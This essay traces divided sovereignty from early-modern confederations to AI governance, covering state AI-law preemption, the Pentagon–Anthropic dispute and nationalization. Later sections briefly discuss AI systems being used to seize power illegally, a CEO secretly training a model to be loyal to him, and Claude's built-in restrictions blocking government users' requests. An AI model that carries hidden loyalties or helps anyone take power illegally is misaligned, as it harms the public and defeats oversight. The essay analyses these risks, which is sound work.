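In December 1787, while Americans debated the proposed Constitution, Madison and his ally Alexander Hamilton published three newspaper essays about unions that had failed or seemed to be failing. Federalist 18 covers two leagues of ancient Greek cities. The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for states' rights, notes that the next two essays take the same approach to the German empire and the Netherlands. According to Bednar, Madison had studied the old confederacies and concluded that wherever the member states kept their sovereignty, rivalry between them eventually destroyed the union.

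Madison and Hamilton, in *The Federalist 20* (1787), conclude that "a sovereignty over sovereigns" makes no sense in theory and leads to violence in practice. A court can fine or jail a person who breaks the law, but a union that makes laws only for governments has to send an army against any government that disobeys. They proposed letting the union govern citizens directly. They were campaigning for the Constitution, so they had reason to make the alternatives look bad.

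### The Holy Roman Empire

Each German prince had what lawyers called territorial superiority. He could tax and judge his subjects, keep soldiers, and make alliances that didn't harm the emperor or the Empire. The historian Peter Wilson argues in *Heart of Europe* (2016) that the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, gave the princes no new powers and left them under imperial law, though many textbooks say it made them fully sovereign. The peace did stop the princes' noble subjects from keeping troops, which left fewer people in control of armed force.

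In the Holy Roman Empire, a new law needed the consent of the emperor, the electors (the princes who chose him) and the other princes. After 1648, Catholics or Protestants could also insist on negotiating a religious question separately, so that a majority couldn't outvote them.

A law of 1495 banned private war between members of the Holy Roman Empire and set up a court for their disputes. The emperor soon added a second court. Neither court had troops, so they relied on princes to enforce their rulings. *The Federalist 19* (Madison and Hamilton, 1787) describes how one prince abused this role. When people in the city of Donauwörth attacked an abbot, the Empire outlawed the city and sent the Duke of Bavaria to punish it. He arrived with ten thousand soldiers and kept the city for himself.

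A century later the system worked better in Mecklenburg-Schwerin, where the duke was using Russian troops to force money out of his nobles. The nobles appealed to the emperor's court, which authorized neighboring rulers to intervene. Hanoverian soldiers occupied the duchy in 1719, and in 1728 the court suspended the duke and put his brother in charge. Hanover held several districts for decades as security for its costs, but it didn't annex the duchy.

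Prussia was too strong for the other members of the Holy Roman Empire to discipline. Frederick II seized Silesia from the Habsburgs, the emperor's family, in 1740 and invaded Saxony in 1756. The members voted to raise an army against him, and he routed it and its French allies in 1757. In July 1806, sixteen princes joined a league under Napoleon's protection. Emperor Francis II, facing a French ultimatum, gave up the crown on August 6 and declared the Empire dissolved, 311 years after the reforms of 1495 and more than a thousand years after Charlemagne's coronation.

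Federalist 19 calls the Holy Roman Empire "a nerveless body" and describes its history as one of wars, disobedience and foreign intrigue. Nineteenth-century Prussian historians, who wanted a strong German state, mostly agreed. Later historians have judged the Empire much more favorably. Winfried Schulze found that after the great peasant revolt of 1525, peasants increasingly took their lords to court instead of rebelling. Wilson describes an order that kept hundreds of small territories alive beside large ones. Both accounts can be accurate, because the courts could protect weak members from each other for centuries but could not restrain a member strong enough to beat the emperor in battle.

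### Poland–Lithuania

Poland and Lithuania merged their parliaments in 1569 but kept separate armies, treasuries and laws. Their nobles elected the king. In 1652 one deputy objected to extending a session of the parliament, the Sejm, and the others accepted that his objection ended it. After that, any deputy could break up a session and cancel everything it had agreed, because its laws passed or failed as a whole. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

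A single-member veto makes bribery cheap. If each of 180 deputies independently has a 1% chance of selling his veto, the chance that at least one sells is about 84%. Under majority rule, a foreign government would have to bribe 90 deputies to block a bill. Poland's neighbors exploited the veto by paying deputies to break up sessions, and in 1764 Russia and Prussia secretly agreed to protect it against reform.

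The nobles also kept the king's army small. A settlement of 1717, which they accepted under Russian pressure, capped it at 24,000 men. By 1740 Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000. Great nobles also had private troops. Noble judges heard final appeals in ordinary cases, but political quarrels often led nobles to form a confederation, an armed league that Polish custom treated as legitimate. Confederations decided by majority vote, which let them get around the veto.

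Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1772. In May 1791 the Sejm, its parliament, adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto, which had let a single deputy block legislation. Russia invaded the following year, and two more partitions ended the state by 1795, 226 years after its founding.

Federalist 19 gives Poland three sentences and treats it as the most striking proof of the harm divided sovereignty does. Jerzy Lukowski's *Liberty's Folly* (1991) blames Poland's fall on the nobles' idea of liberty. Richard Butterwick's *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, 1733–1795* (2020) puts more blame on the neighbors, who destroyed the state while it was recovering. The timing of the last invasion supports Butterwick, since Russia attacked after the reform and not during the decades of paralysis. But the paralysis had kept the army small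 for seventy years, and one year of reform couldn't make up for that.

Poland is also stronger evidence against unanimity than against divided sovereignty. Dividing authority by subject doesn't require anyone to give each legislator a veto.

### The Dutch Republic

Seven Dutch provinces formed a union in 1579 while they were rebelling against Spain. All seven had to agree on war, peace and taxes, and a province often couldn't agree until its cities did. Federalist 20 says that foreign envoys exploited this by lobbying provinces and cities separately, and that in 1726 they delayed one treaty for a year.

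In practice the provinces often broke the rule. They made peace with Spain in 1648 without Zeeland's consent. When some provinces were slow to pay for the army, the others paid first and tried to collect from them later, more than once by force. Madison and Hamilton point out that this worked only because Holland was so much stronger than the other provinces. Holland paid about 58% of the common budget.

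The Dutch provinces had no common supreme court. The stadtholder, a magistrate who also commanded the army, could settle disputes between them when other methods failed. But each province paid its share of the regiments directly, so the stadtholder commanded troops whose pay he didn't control. In 1650, a year before Hobbes published *Leviathan*, the stadtholder and Holland came into conflict much as Hobbes feared. To save money after the peace with Spain, Holland began dismissing regiments it paid for. The stadtholder, William II, arrested six of Holland's leading politicians and sent troops to seize Amsterdam. The troops got lost in the dark, and the city shut its gates after a mail courier warned it.

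Holland then gave way on the size of the army, but William died of smallpox about three months later. Holland and most of the other provinces left his office empty until 1672. If he had lived, he might have gained control of both the army and the treasury, the outcome Hobbes would have expected.

The Dutch Republic lasted 216 years. By the time Federalist 20 described "imbecility in the government," the Republic had just lost a war with Britain, and a Prussian army had invaded to restore the stadtholder's power. Four special assemblies had tried and failed to reform the constitution. But the Republic had come through its long war of independence from Spain under the same constitution, and in 1672 it survived a simultaneous attack by France, England and two German bishops. The historian Jonathan Israel, in *The Dutch Republic* (1995), describes it as closer to a confederation on paper but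 to a federation in practice. French troops and Dutch revolutionaries overthrew it in 1795, and a constitution of 1798 made the country a unitary state.

### The United States

Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, major decisions needed nine of the thirteen states and amendments needed all of them. Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't tax anyone, and the states paid less than half of what it asked for. In 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block a tax on imports. In 1787 the framers of the Constitution ignored the unanimity rule for amendments. Their text would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that had.

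Historians disagree about why the framers of the US Constitution wanted a stronger central government. Bednar cites the political scientist William Riker, who thought the main reason was the military threat from Britain and Spain. Five of the eleven faults that Madison listed in the system under the Articles of Confederation concerned military weakness. Woody Holton, in *Unruly Americans and the Origins of the Constitution* (2007), puts more weight on investors' anger at state legislatures that had given relief to debtors and taxpayers.

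The new arrangement held for 72 years. In a 1998 essay, Weingast traced much of its stability to a balance in the Senate, where slave and free states had equal numbers for most of the period before 1850. Each side could therefore block laws that threatened it. But the free states grew faster, and by 1860 they had about 19 million people against 12 million in the slave states, a third of whom were enslaved. In 1857 the Supreme Court had tried to settle part of the dispute by ruling that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the western territories, but many northerners didn't accept the ruling as final.

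Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying any slave states, and eleven of them left the Union. The regular army had only about 16,000 men, so both sides built their armies largely from volunteers the states recruited. Madison had wanted the states to have enough armed force to resist a tyrannical federal government. The seceding states used theirs to defend slavery, in a war that killed roughly 700,000 people.

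After the Civil War, the American states kept their own governments, courts and equal votes in the Senate. They lost any claim to a right to leave the Union, and constitutional amendments gave the federal government power to protect people against their own states. The federal government also gained more control over armed force. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent paratroopers, and the students entered the school.

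The boundary between federal and state power is again in dispute over AI. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, but Congress hasn't passed one that settles the matter. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That December, President Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. The following April, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a suit by the company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations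 on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In November Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed letting states keep stricter laws, though someone would still have to decide which laws are stricter. The dispute over state AI laws will go to a Democratic House in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's decision to weaken its law suggests that lawsuits can change state law even if the president has no authority to repeal it.

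### The European Union

The European Union grew out of a coal and steel community that six countries started in 1952, and it now has 27 members. Any member can block a decision on taxes, foreign policy or admitting new countries. In December 2023 Hungary alone held up €50 billion of aid for Ukraine, then agreed to it seven weeks later. Most other laws need the support of at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, and they usually need the approval of the elected European Parliament too.

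In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European Economic Community law overrides national law, although this was not in any treaty. The court had no police to enforce the ruling. In *Establishing the Supremacy of European Law* (2001), the political scientist Karen Alter explains that many national judges accepted it because it gave lower-court judges more power. They could get around the higher courts in their own country by sending a question to the European court.

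Germany's Constitutional Court has never fully accepted the doctrine that EU law overrides national law. In May 2020 it declared that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a case about the European Central Bank's bond purchases, and that the EU court's judgment didn't bind Germany. The German parliament then reviewed the bank's reasons for the purchases and accepted them. The European Commission started legal action against Germany but dropped it after the government promised to respect EU law, though both courts still claim the final say on the limits of the EU's powers.

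Two courts have disagreed for half a century about which of them has the final say, and the dispute has not led to war. This counts against the claim that people cannot live together in peace until such a question is settled. But the European Union's members have relied mainly on NATO for their defense, so the Union's institutions have never had to hold together during a fight for survival.

The right to leave, explicit in the European Union's treaties since 2009, may also help to keep the peace. Britain left more than three and a half years after its referendum, and the dispute was bitter, but no one threatened to keep it in by force. The same right gives the Union less power over a member that cares little about what it would lose by leaving.

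### Was somebody secretly in charge?

A follower of Hobbes would say that each of these unions had a hidden sovereign. We can test that by identifying one body in advance and checking whether it kept winning disputes with the others.

The Dutch Republic comes closest to passing this test. Federalist 20 quotes a French writer, the Abbé Mably, who thought the union could never have survived without the stadtholder to push the provinces along. It also quotes the English diplomat William Temple, who said Holland took over this role whenever there was no stadtholder. The union seems to have needed a leader, but that leader was sometimes the stadtholder and sometimes Holland, and in 1650 neither could simply command the other.

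Poland–Lithuania also had a decider, which was Russia. In 1767 Russia's ambassador had four leading opponents, two of them bishops, arrested and deported to Russia, though he had no recognized right to do so. Russia had effective control while the Sejm still had final authority, which shows that a legal veto gives little protection when someone else has the only large army.

The Holy Roman Emperor doesn't fit well with Bodin and Hobbes's idea of a final decider with a single will. He could remove a duke of Mecklenburg, but he couldn't make Prussia give back Silesia. The American federal government has looked much more like a final decider since 1865, but it still can't lawfully abolish a state, and governors regularly refuse to help carry out federal policies. In the European Union, the member governments can rewrite the treaties, but only if they all agree, so they hardly have a single will.

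Several of these unions therefore depended on one member or office that was much stronger than the rest. That supports a modest version of Hobbes's argument, that shared power works better when somebody can break a deadlock. But the other members could often refuse, delay or demand something in return for their help, so it doesn't show that the leader was sovereign.

### How much five cases can prove

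These unions add up to 1,072 years, counting the Empire from 1495 and the American confederation separately from the federation. They had five breakdowns, or about one every 214 years: the end of the Empire, of Poland–Lithuania, of the Dutch Republic and of the American confederation, plus the American Civil War. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 92 years to one in 660, assuming breakdowns were independent and equally likely in any year.

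The five cases weren't independent of one another, either. Three of the unions fell between 1795 and 1806, when a few strong military powers were redrawing Europe's borders. Those powers destroyed undivided states as well. Venice, which a single council of nobles had governed for centuries, fell to Napoleon in 1797. France had one of the most centralized governments in Europe, and between 1792 and 1870 it went through three republics, two empires and two more monarchies. A fair comparison would need the failure rate of unitary states with similar size and neighbors, which these five cases can't provide.

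The choice of cases also affects the conclusion. Federalist 19 dismisses the Swiss cantons as scarcely a confederacy and says that religious quarrels had in effect split them. Yet they stayed together until the French invaded in 1798, and after a short civil war in 1847 they became a federation that still exists. Adding Switzerland, Canada and Australia to the sample would make divided sovereignty look safer, while adding Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union would make it look more dangerous. The sample is enough to refute the claim that shared sovereignty always collapses quickly, but not to predict how long a new arrangement would last.

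A government can last a long time without being good. Polish nobles enjoyed their liberty while most of the population were serfs, and the balance between free and slave states in the US Senate protected slavery.

### The conditions AI could change

The members' relative strength usually changed slowly. Prussia took about a century to match the emperor's power, and the free states took seventy years to outgrow the slave states. Slow change gave people time to bargain, as Congress did over slavery in 1820 and 1850, although those bargains only postponed the war. A member that produces a tenth of a union's output and grows by 5% a year while the others grow by 3% would take about 114 years to reach half the total. If AI raised its growth to 30% a year and the others stayed at 3%, it would pass half within ten years. If the constitution adjusts seats after a census every ten years, the allocation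 could be badly out of date before the next census.

Having their own armed forces gave member states bargaining power, which AI could take away even if the weapons stayed where they were. At Little Rock, the president took over the governor's troops by giving an order, but thousands of guardsmen still had to decide to obey it. If the center could take over a state's robots through a software update, it wouldn't need anyone's consent. States could protect themselves by controlling the updates to their own systems, but this would also protect a state that wanted to use its robots against its own citizens.

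Courts worked well when the losing side expected to need them again and other members were willing to enforce their rulings. The Swiss managed with a simple procedure. According to Federalist 19, each side in a dispute chose four judges from neutral cantons, who picked an umpire if they disagreed. Cases in the imperial courts could drag on for decades, and AI might speed up such work. But courts without troops also depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems replaced those officials, whoever wrote the systems' instructions could decide which rulings were carried out.

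Outside threats have held some unions together and broken up others. Federalist 19 credits fear of powerful neighbors with holding together both the Holy Roman Empire and the Swiss cantons, and the same fear helped produce the US Constitution. A race for AI could have a similar effect. President Trump's order on state AI laws already cites a race with "adversaries" as a reason for a single national standard. Such pressure might keep a union from breaking up while moving power to its center.

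AI may also make it easier for foreign governments to interfere. Russia and Prussia had to find Polish deputies who would take their money, and foreign envoys in the Netherlands had to lobby each city in turn. AI could help a government study every official who holds a veto, write a different message for each, and find the one easiest to bribe, blackmail or persuade. Unions that let a single member block a decision would be the most exposed. Majority voting would reduce that risk, but small members would lose the veto that often persuaded them to join.

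## Can a government and an AI company share power?

Governments can end up sharing power with companies as well as with other governments. The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, raised armies, collected taxes and judged lawsuits. Swati Srivastava writes in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) that by 1800 the company ruled a fifth of the world with a larger military force than England's. AI companies have no armies or territory, but in 2026 the US government has repeatedly clashed with one of them over who controls a technology the government wants.

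### A trading company with an army

The East India Company got its powers from the Crown a few at a time. Its founding charter let it make laws and punish offenders, as long as its laws didn't conflict with England's. In 1661 the king let it raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. He gave it Bombay in 1669, and by 1677 it could mint money. Bodin thought a sovereign could never share most of these powers with a subject.

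The East India Company's power began as delegation, but neither the Crown nor Parliament could simply cancel the grants, and the Company gradually found other grounds for its authority. In the 1680s it won a lawsuit against Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had planned a voyage to Asia without its license. The court based the Company's monopoly on the king's authority, but added that long possession of the trade "will in time give a right." In 1757 the Company conquered Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. Because this grant came from an Asian ruler, the directors argued that the British government had no claim to the money.

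Srivastava used the records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 to study whether it came to think of itself as sovereign. The word "sovereignty" was not yet well established, so she looked mainly for claims about "rights." For 1750 to 1775, she also counted how often the subject came up on the directors' agenda. It came up more often around peace agreements with French and Dutch rivals and after the tax grant of 1765, and most often in 1773, when Parliament was imposing new controls.

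Srivastava concludes that the East India Company came to treat its authority as its own right rather than a privilege granted by the Crown. In 1698 it had defended its "rights, privileges, and inheritances" to Parliament, but in 1772 it spoke only of rights. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest of Bengal, described the Company to Parliament in 1769 as "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country," without mentioning any grant from the Crown. Srivastava thinks war caused much of this change, because each peace negotiation forced the Company to say what it was entitled to.

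The records are better evidence of what the directors said than of what they believed. A company under threat from Parliament has good reason to describe its powers as rights rather than privileges, which are easier to take back. The change may also have been less sudden than the wording suggests, since the directors already thought in the 1680s that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales.

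But the Company's behavior had changed too. In 1769 the Crown asked the Company to give a royal naval commander a vote in its councils in India. The directors refused him a vote on war and peace, and let him join those discussions only when the king's own forces were fighting.

### How Parliament took the power back

In 1767 Parliament looked into who owned the revenues of Bengal, then accepted £400,000 a year from the East India Company instead of settling the question. Within three years, corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade had left the Company unable to pay and in need of a rescue.

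| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Gave it a bailout of about £1.5 million and created a governor-general | Its trade monopoly and its own councils in India |
| 1784 | Appointed six commissioners to supervise it and banned wars of conquest | Everyday government and most appointments |
| 1833 | Ended its trade | The administration of its territories |
| 1858 | Put India under direct British rule | Nothing in India, and it closed in 1874 |

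The East India Company fought hardest over who would appoint its officials in India. A letter and its reply took ten months, long enough for an official to start and end a war, so whoever appointed the officials largely determined policy. AI creates a similar problem through speed instead of distance. If a military AI system has to act within seconds, there is no time to consult a general or the AI company, so the decision depends on how the system's developers trained it.

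Distance also made the law of 1784 hard to enforce. The Company fought the Indian state of Mysore again from 1789 to 1792 and from 1798 to 1799. In 1788 the politician Edmund Burke opened the impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general. Burke called the Company "a subordinate sovereign power," supreme over the matters it handled but answerable to the state that had lent it power. Hastings had claimed that the Company's sovereignty over conquered Benares came from Mughal law, not Parliament. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings after seven years.

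Parliament eventually won because the Company's directors and many of its shareholders lived in London, and because the Company depended on British loans and a charter that Parliament had to renew. The Company fought Parliament through petitions and friendly MPs, and never used its troops against Britain. Parliament ended the Company's rule in India after a large rebellion there in 1857.

The power that the British state had delegated to the East India Company turned into something close to divided power. For years both claimed final authority over Bengal, and nobody above them could settle the dispute. The state then took the power back in stages over the 85 years after its first major law on the Company. This is encouraging for governments that worry about powerful companies, but much less so for the people those companies rule. Indians had no vote in the Company, and they got none in Parliament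 when the state took over.

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have no charter that a government could withdraw. But their staff and much of their equipment are in the United States, where an order from Washington arrives in minutes rather than five months.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms of use always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

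That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

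On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Like the untargeted group in Weingast's resistance game, it had little reason to join the dispute, and it also stood to gain a customer. But OpenAI and Google employees, 149 former judges, retired senior officers and several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

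Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk under two laws. One, from 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might use the supplier's products for sabotage. Under the other, from 2018, companies can challenge decisions in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the label under the 2018 law covers a wide range of information technology but applies only to Pentagon purchases.

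| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | The label under the 2010 law, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | The label under the 2018 law |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
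| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin called the government's measures an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power." A customer can end a contract, but it can't normally forbid others to trade with the supplier. She also doubted that the Pentagon feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims because the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority in telling agencies to stop using its products.

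The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was up to the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks of a new military technology. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had found no sign of malice or negligence in one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

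Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for disagreeing with the government, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems. Neither court decided whether the government could force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

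The courts disagreed more sharply about trust. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Lin wrote that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. If the Pentagon can't check what is inside a model, it has to trust whoever trained it, including the companies it chose instead of Anthropic.

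The legal fight has already narrowed the government's demands. Hegseth had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic. In court, the Justice Department said that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

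### Orders, requests and promises

The Pentagon dispute was about the terms on which the government could use a model. The Commerce Department's June 12 export-control order stopped everyone from using Anthropic's two most advanced models until the company restored them on July 1.

An executive order the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a company that has just seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to take part. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

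The Information reported in November 2026 that Trump administration officials would not explain how their AI testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published rules, a company can't easily show that the government has broken them, and Congress and the public have trouble telling whether the government is checking for dangerous abilities or rewarding companies it likes.

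The "morally binding" agreement that President Trump and AI executives signed on September 29 has the opposite weakness, because no public authority can enforce it. Hobbes would have called its promises mere words. Like the £400,000 a year that Parliament accepted in 1767, the agreement lets both sides put off deciding who is in charge.

### Can the state compel what it needs?

In one view, the events of 2026 confirm that the state is sovereign. The government shut off two of the world's best models with a single order, and it could cut a company off from a major customer. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, argues that a company can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations," because officials who answer to voters should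 set the terms of war.

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with it. He said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

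AFPI also accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, and Lin accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. So they agree on what should happen when the company and the government are each free to stop dealing with the other. They disagree about a company that is already part of the military's systems, and neither says much about what to do if no other supplier is good enough.

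The opposing view is that the government depends on companies it can't replace. The government called Anthropic a danger to national security but insisted on using Claude for up to six more months. In April, while its lawyers were defending the label, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

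The government could, however, replace Anthropic fairly easily in February, because OpenAI was willing and its models were nearly as good. The government depends on the leading companies as a group. If all of them had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use worse models or try to compel a company. Competition makes such an agreement unlikely, and rivals who made one might break antitrust law. A single company would have much more leverage if it got so far ahead that it could threaten the state, as Cotra fears.

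A government can also stop a company's work much more easily than it can make the company work well. Anyone can see whether a model is still on sale, but engineers ordered to build a better one against their will could quit or do a poor job that officials might take months to notice. The June order is therefore strong evidence that the state can block a model, but only weak evidence that it could get one by force.

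Legally, the United States does not share sovereignty with AI companies, because Congress could settle the original dispute by passing a law. If it banned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, for example, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei would decide the question. In practice, though, the government and the companies share control, and the government's share depends on having several companies to choose from.

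A company can also gain power without the state losing any. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) rejects the usual zero-sum view. It sorts relations between states and AI companies into four modes, in which either side's power can grow or erode through dealing with the other, and treats political, economic and technical power separately. Its cases come from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that their evidence is limited and focuses on great powers.

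The East India Company and the British state strengthened each other. The Crown's charter gave the company a monopoly, and the company's conquests brought Britain money and territory. Anthropic and the Pentagon also strengthened each other until 2026, since Anthropic gained a large customer and the military gained a capable model.

When a government and a company both gain power, everyone else may lose some. Bengal's taxpayers did not benefit from the East India Company's friendship with its supporters in Parliament. One of the likelier routes to rule by a few people is for a head of government to join forces with a leading AI company. So an occasional public fight between the two may be healthier than a close partnership, though a government that can punish a company for criticizing it could end the fight quickly.

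### Would nationalization help?

If the government owned the leading AI companies, it would not have to negotiate with them. Supporters could say that decisions about such a powerful technology belong with people voters can remove. State ownership would also reduce the risk that a chief executive secretly trained a model to be loyal to him, since he would no longer run the company.

A president probably couldn't nationalize a company alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The ruling offers some protection against a sudden takeover. But a president might get much of the same control through contracts, export orders and informal requests, without a vote in Congress.

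The main objection to nationalization is that it moves concentrated power instead of breaking it up. The president already commands the army. If he also controlled the training of the army's AI, no separate company could refuse to remove a limit on what the AI will do. When the British government took over India in 1858, the same territory, taxes and army passed from the East India Company to the state.

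Some invented numbers show when this objection is strongest. Suppose there is one company, and in 5% of years the president wants to use its AI to hold on to power illegally. The company helps him one time in five, so he succeeds in 1% of years. Suppose the company's leaders also try to seize power in 5% of years and the government fails to stop them one time in five, which adds another 1%. The total risk is about 2% a year. If the government owned the company and nobody inside it refused orders, the leaders' attempts would end, but the president would succeed every time he tried, which is 5% of years. Nationalization would be safer only if the private company would have helped the president more than four times in five.

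With three companies, the comparison is much closer. The president needs only one of them to help, and if each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, there is a 49% chance that at least one agrees. His attempts then succeed in about 2.4% of years. The companies' leaders might also try to seize power, which adds about 3 percentage points, so the total is slightly above the 5% under nationalization. The three companies could lower that figure by helping to stop one another. But OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon, which nobody suggests was illegal, is a reminder that one company's refusal may achieve little when a rival is ready to take its place.

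Much also depends on who would run a nationalized company. Congress could put it under a board, with the president, the Senate and the courts each helping to choose the members, and require the board's consent before anyone retrained a military model. Public ownership would then divide control more than private ownership does now. But in a crisis a president would have strong reasons to bypass the board, and its members would need staff who obeyed them instead of the president.

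Nationalization could also weaken the United States, at least for a while. Some of the best engineers might leave, and investors might stop paying for new data centers. If the project succeeded anyway, foreign governments would face a rival state that controlled both a large army and the most capable AI, and could no longer buy that AI from a private company.

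## Can rival states bind each other over AI?

If the United States built an AI system that could overpower every other country, China would have little reason to believe a promise never to use it that way, because nobody could make the United States keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able to break it. A rival that expects this may attack while it still can.

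### Why two states that want peace might fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys wealth, so some division of what they are fighting over would nearly always leave both sides better off. He found that leaders might fail to reach such a deal mainly because they have secrets about their own strength and a motive to bluff, or because they can't trust each other to keep the bargain.

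Suppose two states, North and South, share an income of 100 a year for five years. If they go to war, the winner takes all the remaining income and each side loses 10. In year one, each has an even chance of winning. From year two onward, North's chance rises to 90% because it will have much better AI.

South can expect 240 from attacking at once, which is half of 500 minus 10. To prevent this, North could give South the whole 100 in year one. But from year two North could get 350 by fighting (90% of 400, minus 10), so it would leave South at most 50. Peace is therefore worth at most 150 to South. If North dictated the terms, South would get only 130, because from year two North would offer just the 30 that South could expect from a war it would probably lose. Since both amounts are less than 240, South attacks in year one.

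An even split for all five years would have given each state 250 instead of 240. South would accept that split if something could make North keep to it. More talks wouldn't help, because neither state has misunderstood the other or miscounted.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this happens when power shifts by more in one period than both sides save by avoiding war. The outcome depends on how fast power shifts. If North's chance of winning rose by ten points a year, it would still reach 90% in year five, but the two could stay at peace. South could take 90 in year one, then 70, 50, 30 and 10, for a total of 250. At every point, each side would do better by keeping to that schedule than by fighting. An intelligence explosion could turn a gradual shift like this into one like the sudden jump in year two.

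A verified limit on North's AI could leave the two states unequal and still make peace possible. It would work if it kept North's later chance of winning at or below 67.5%, because North could then credibly offer South the 240 that South would expect from war. If North could dictate terms from year two, that chance would have to stay at or below 62.5%.

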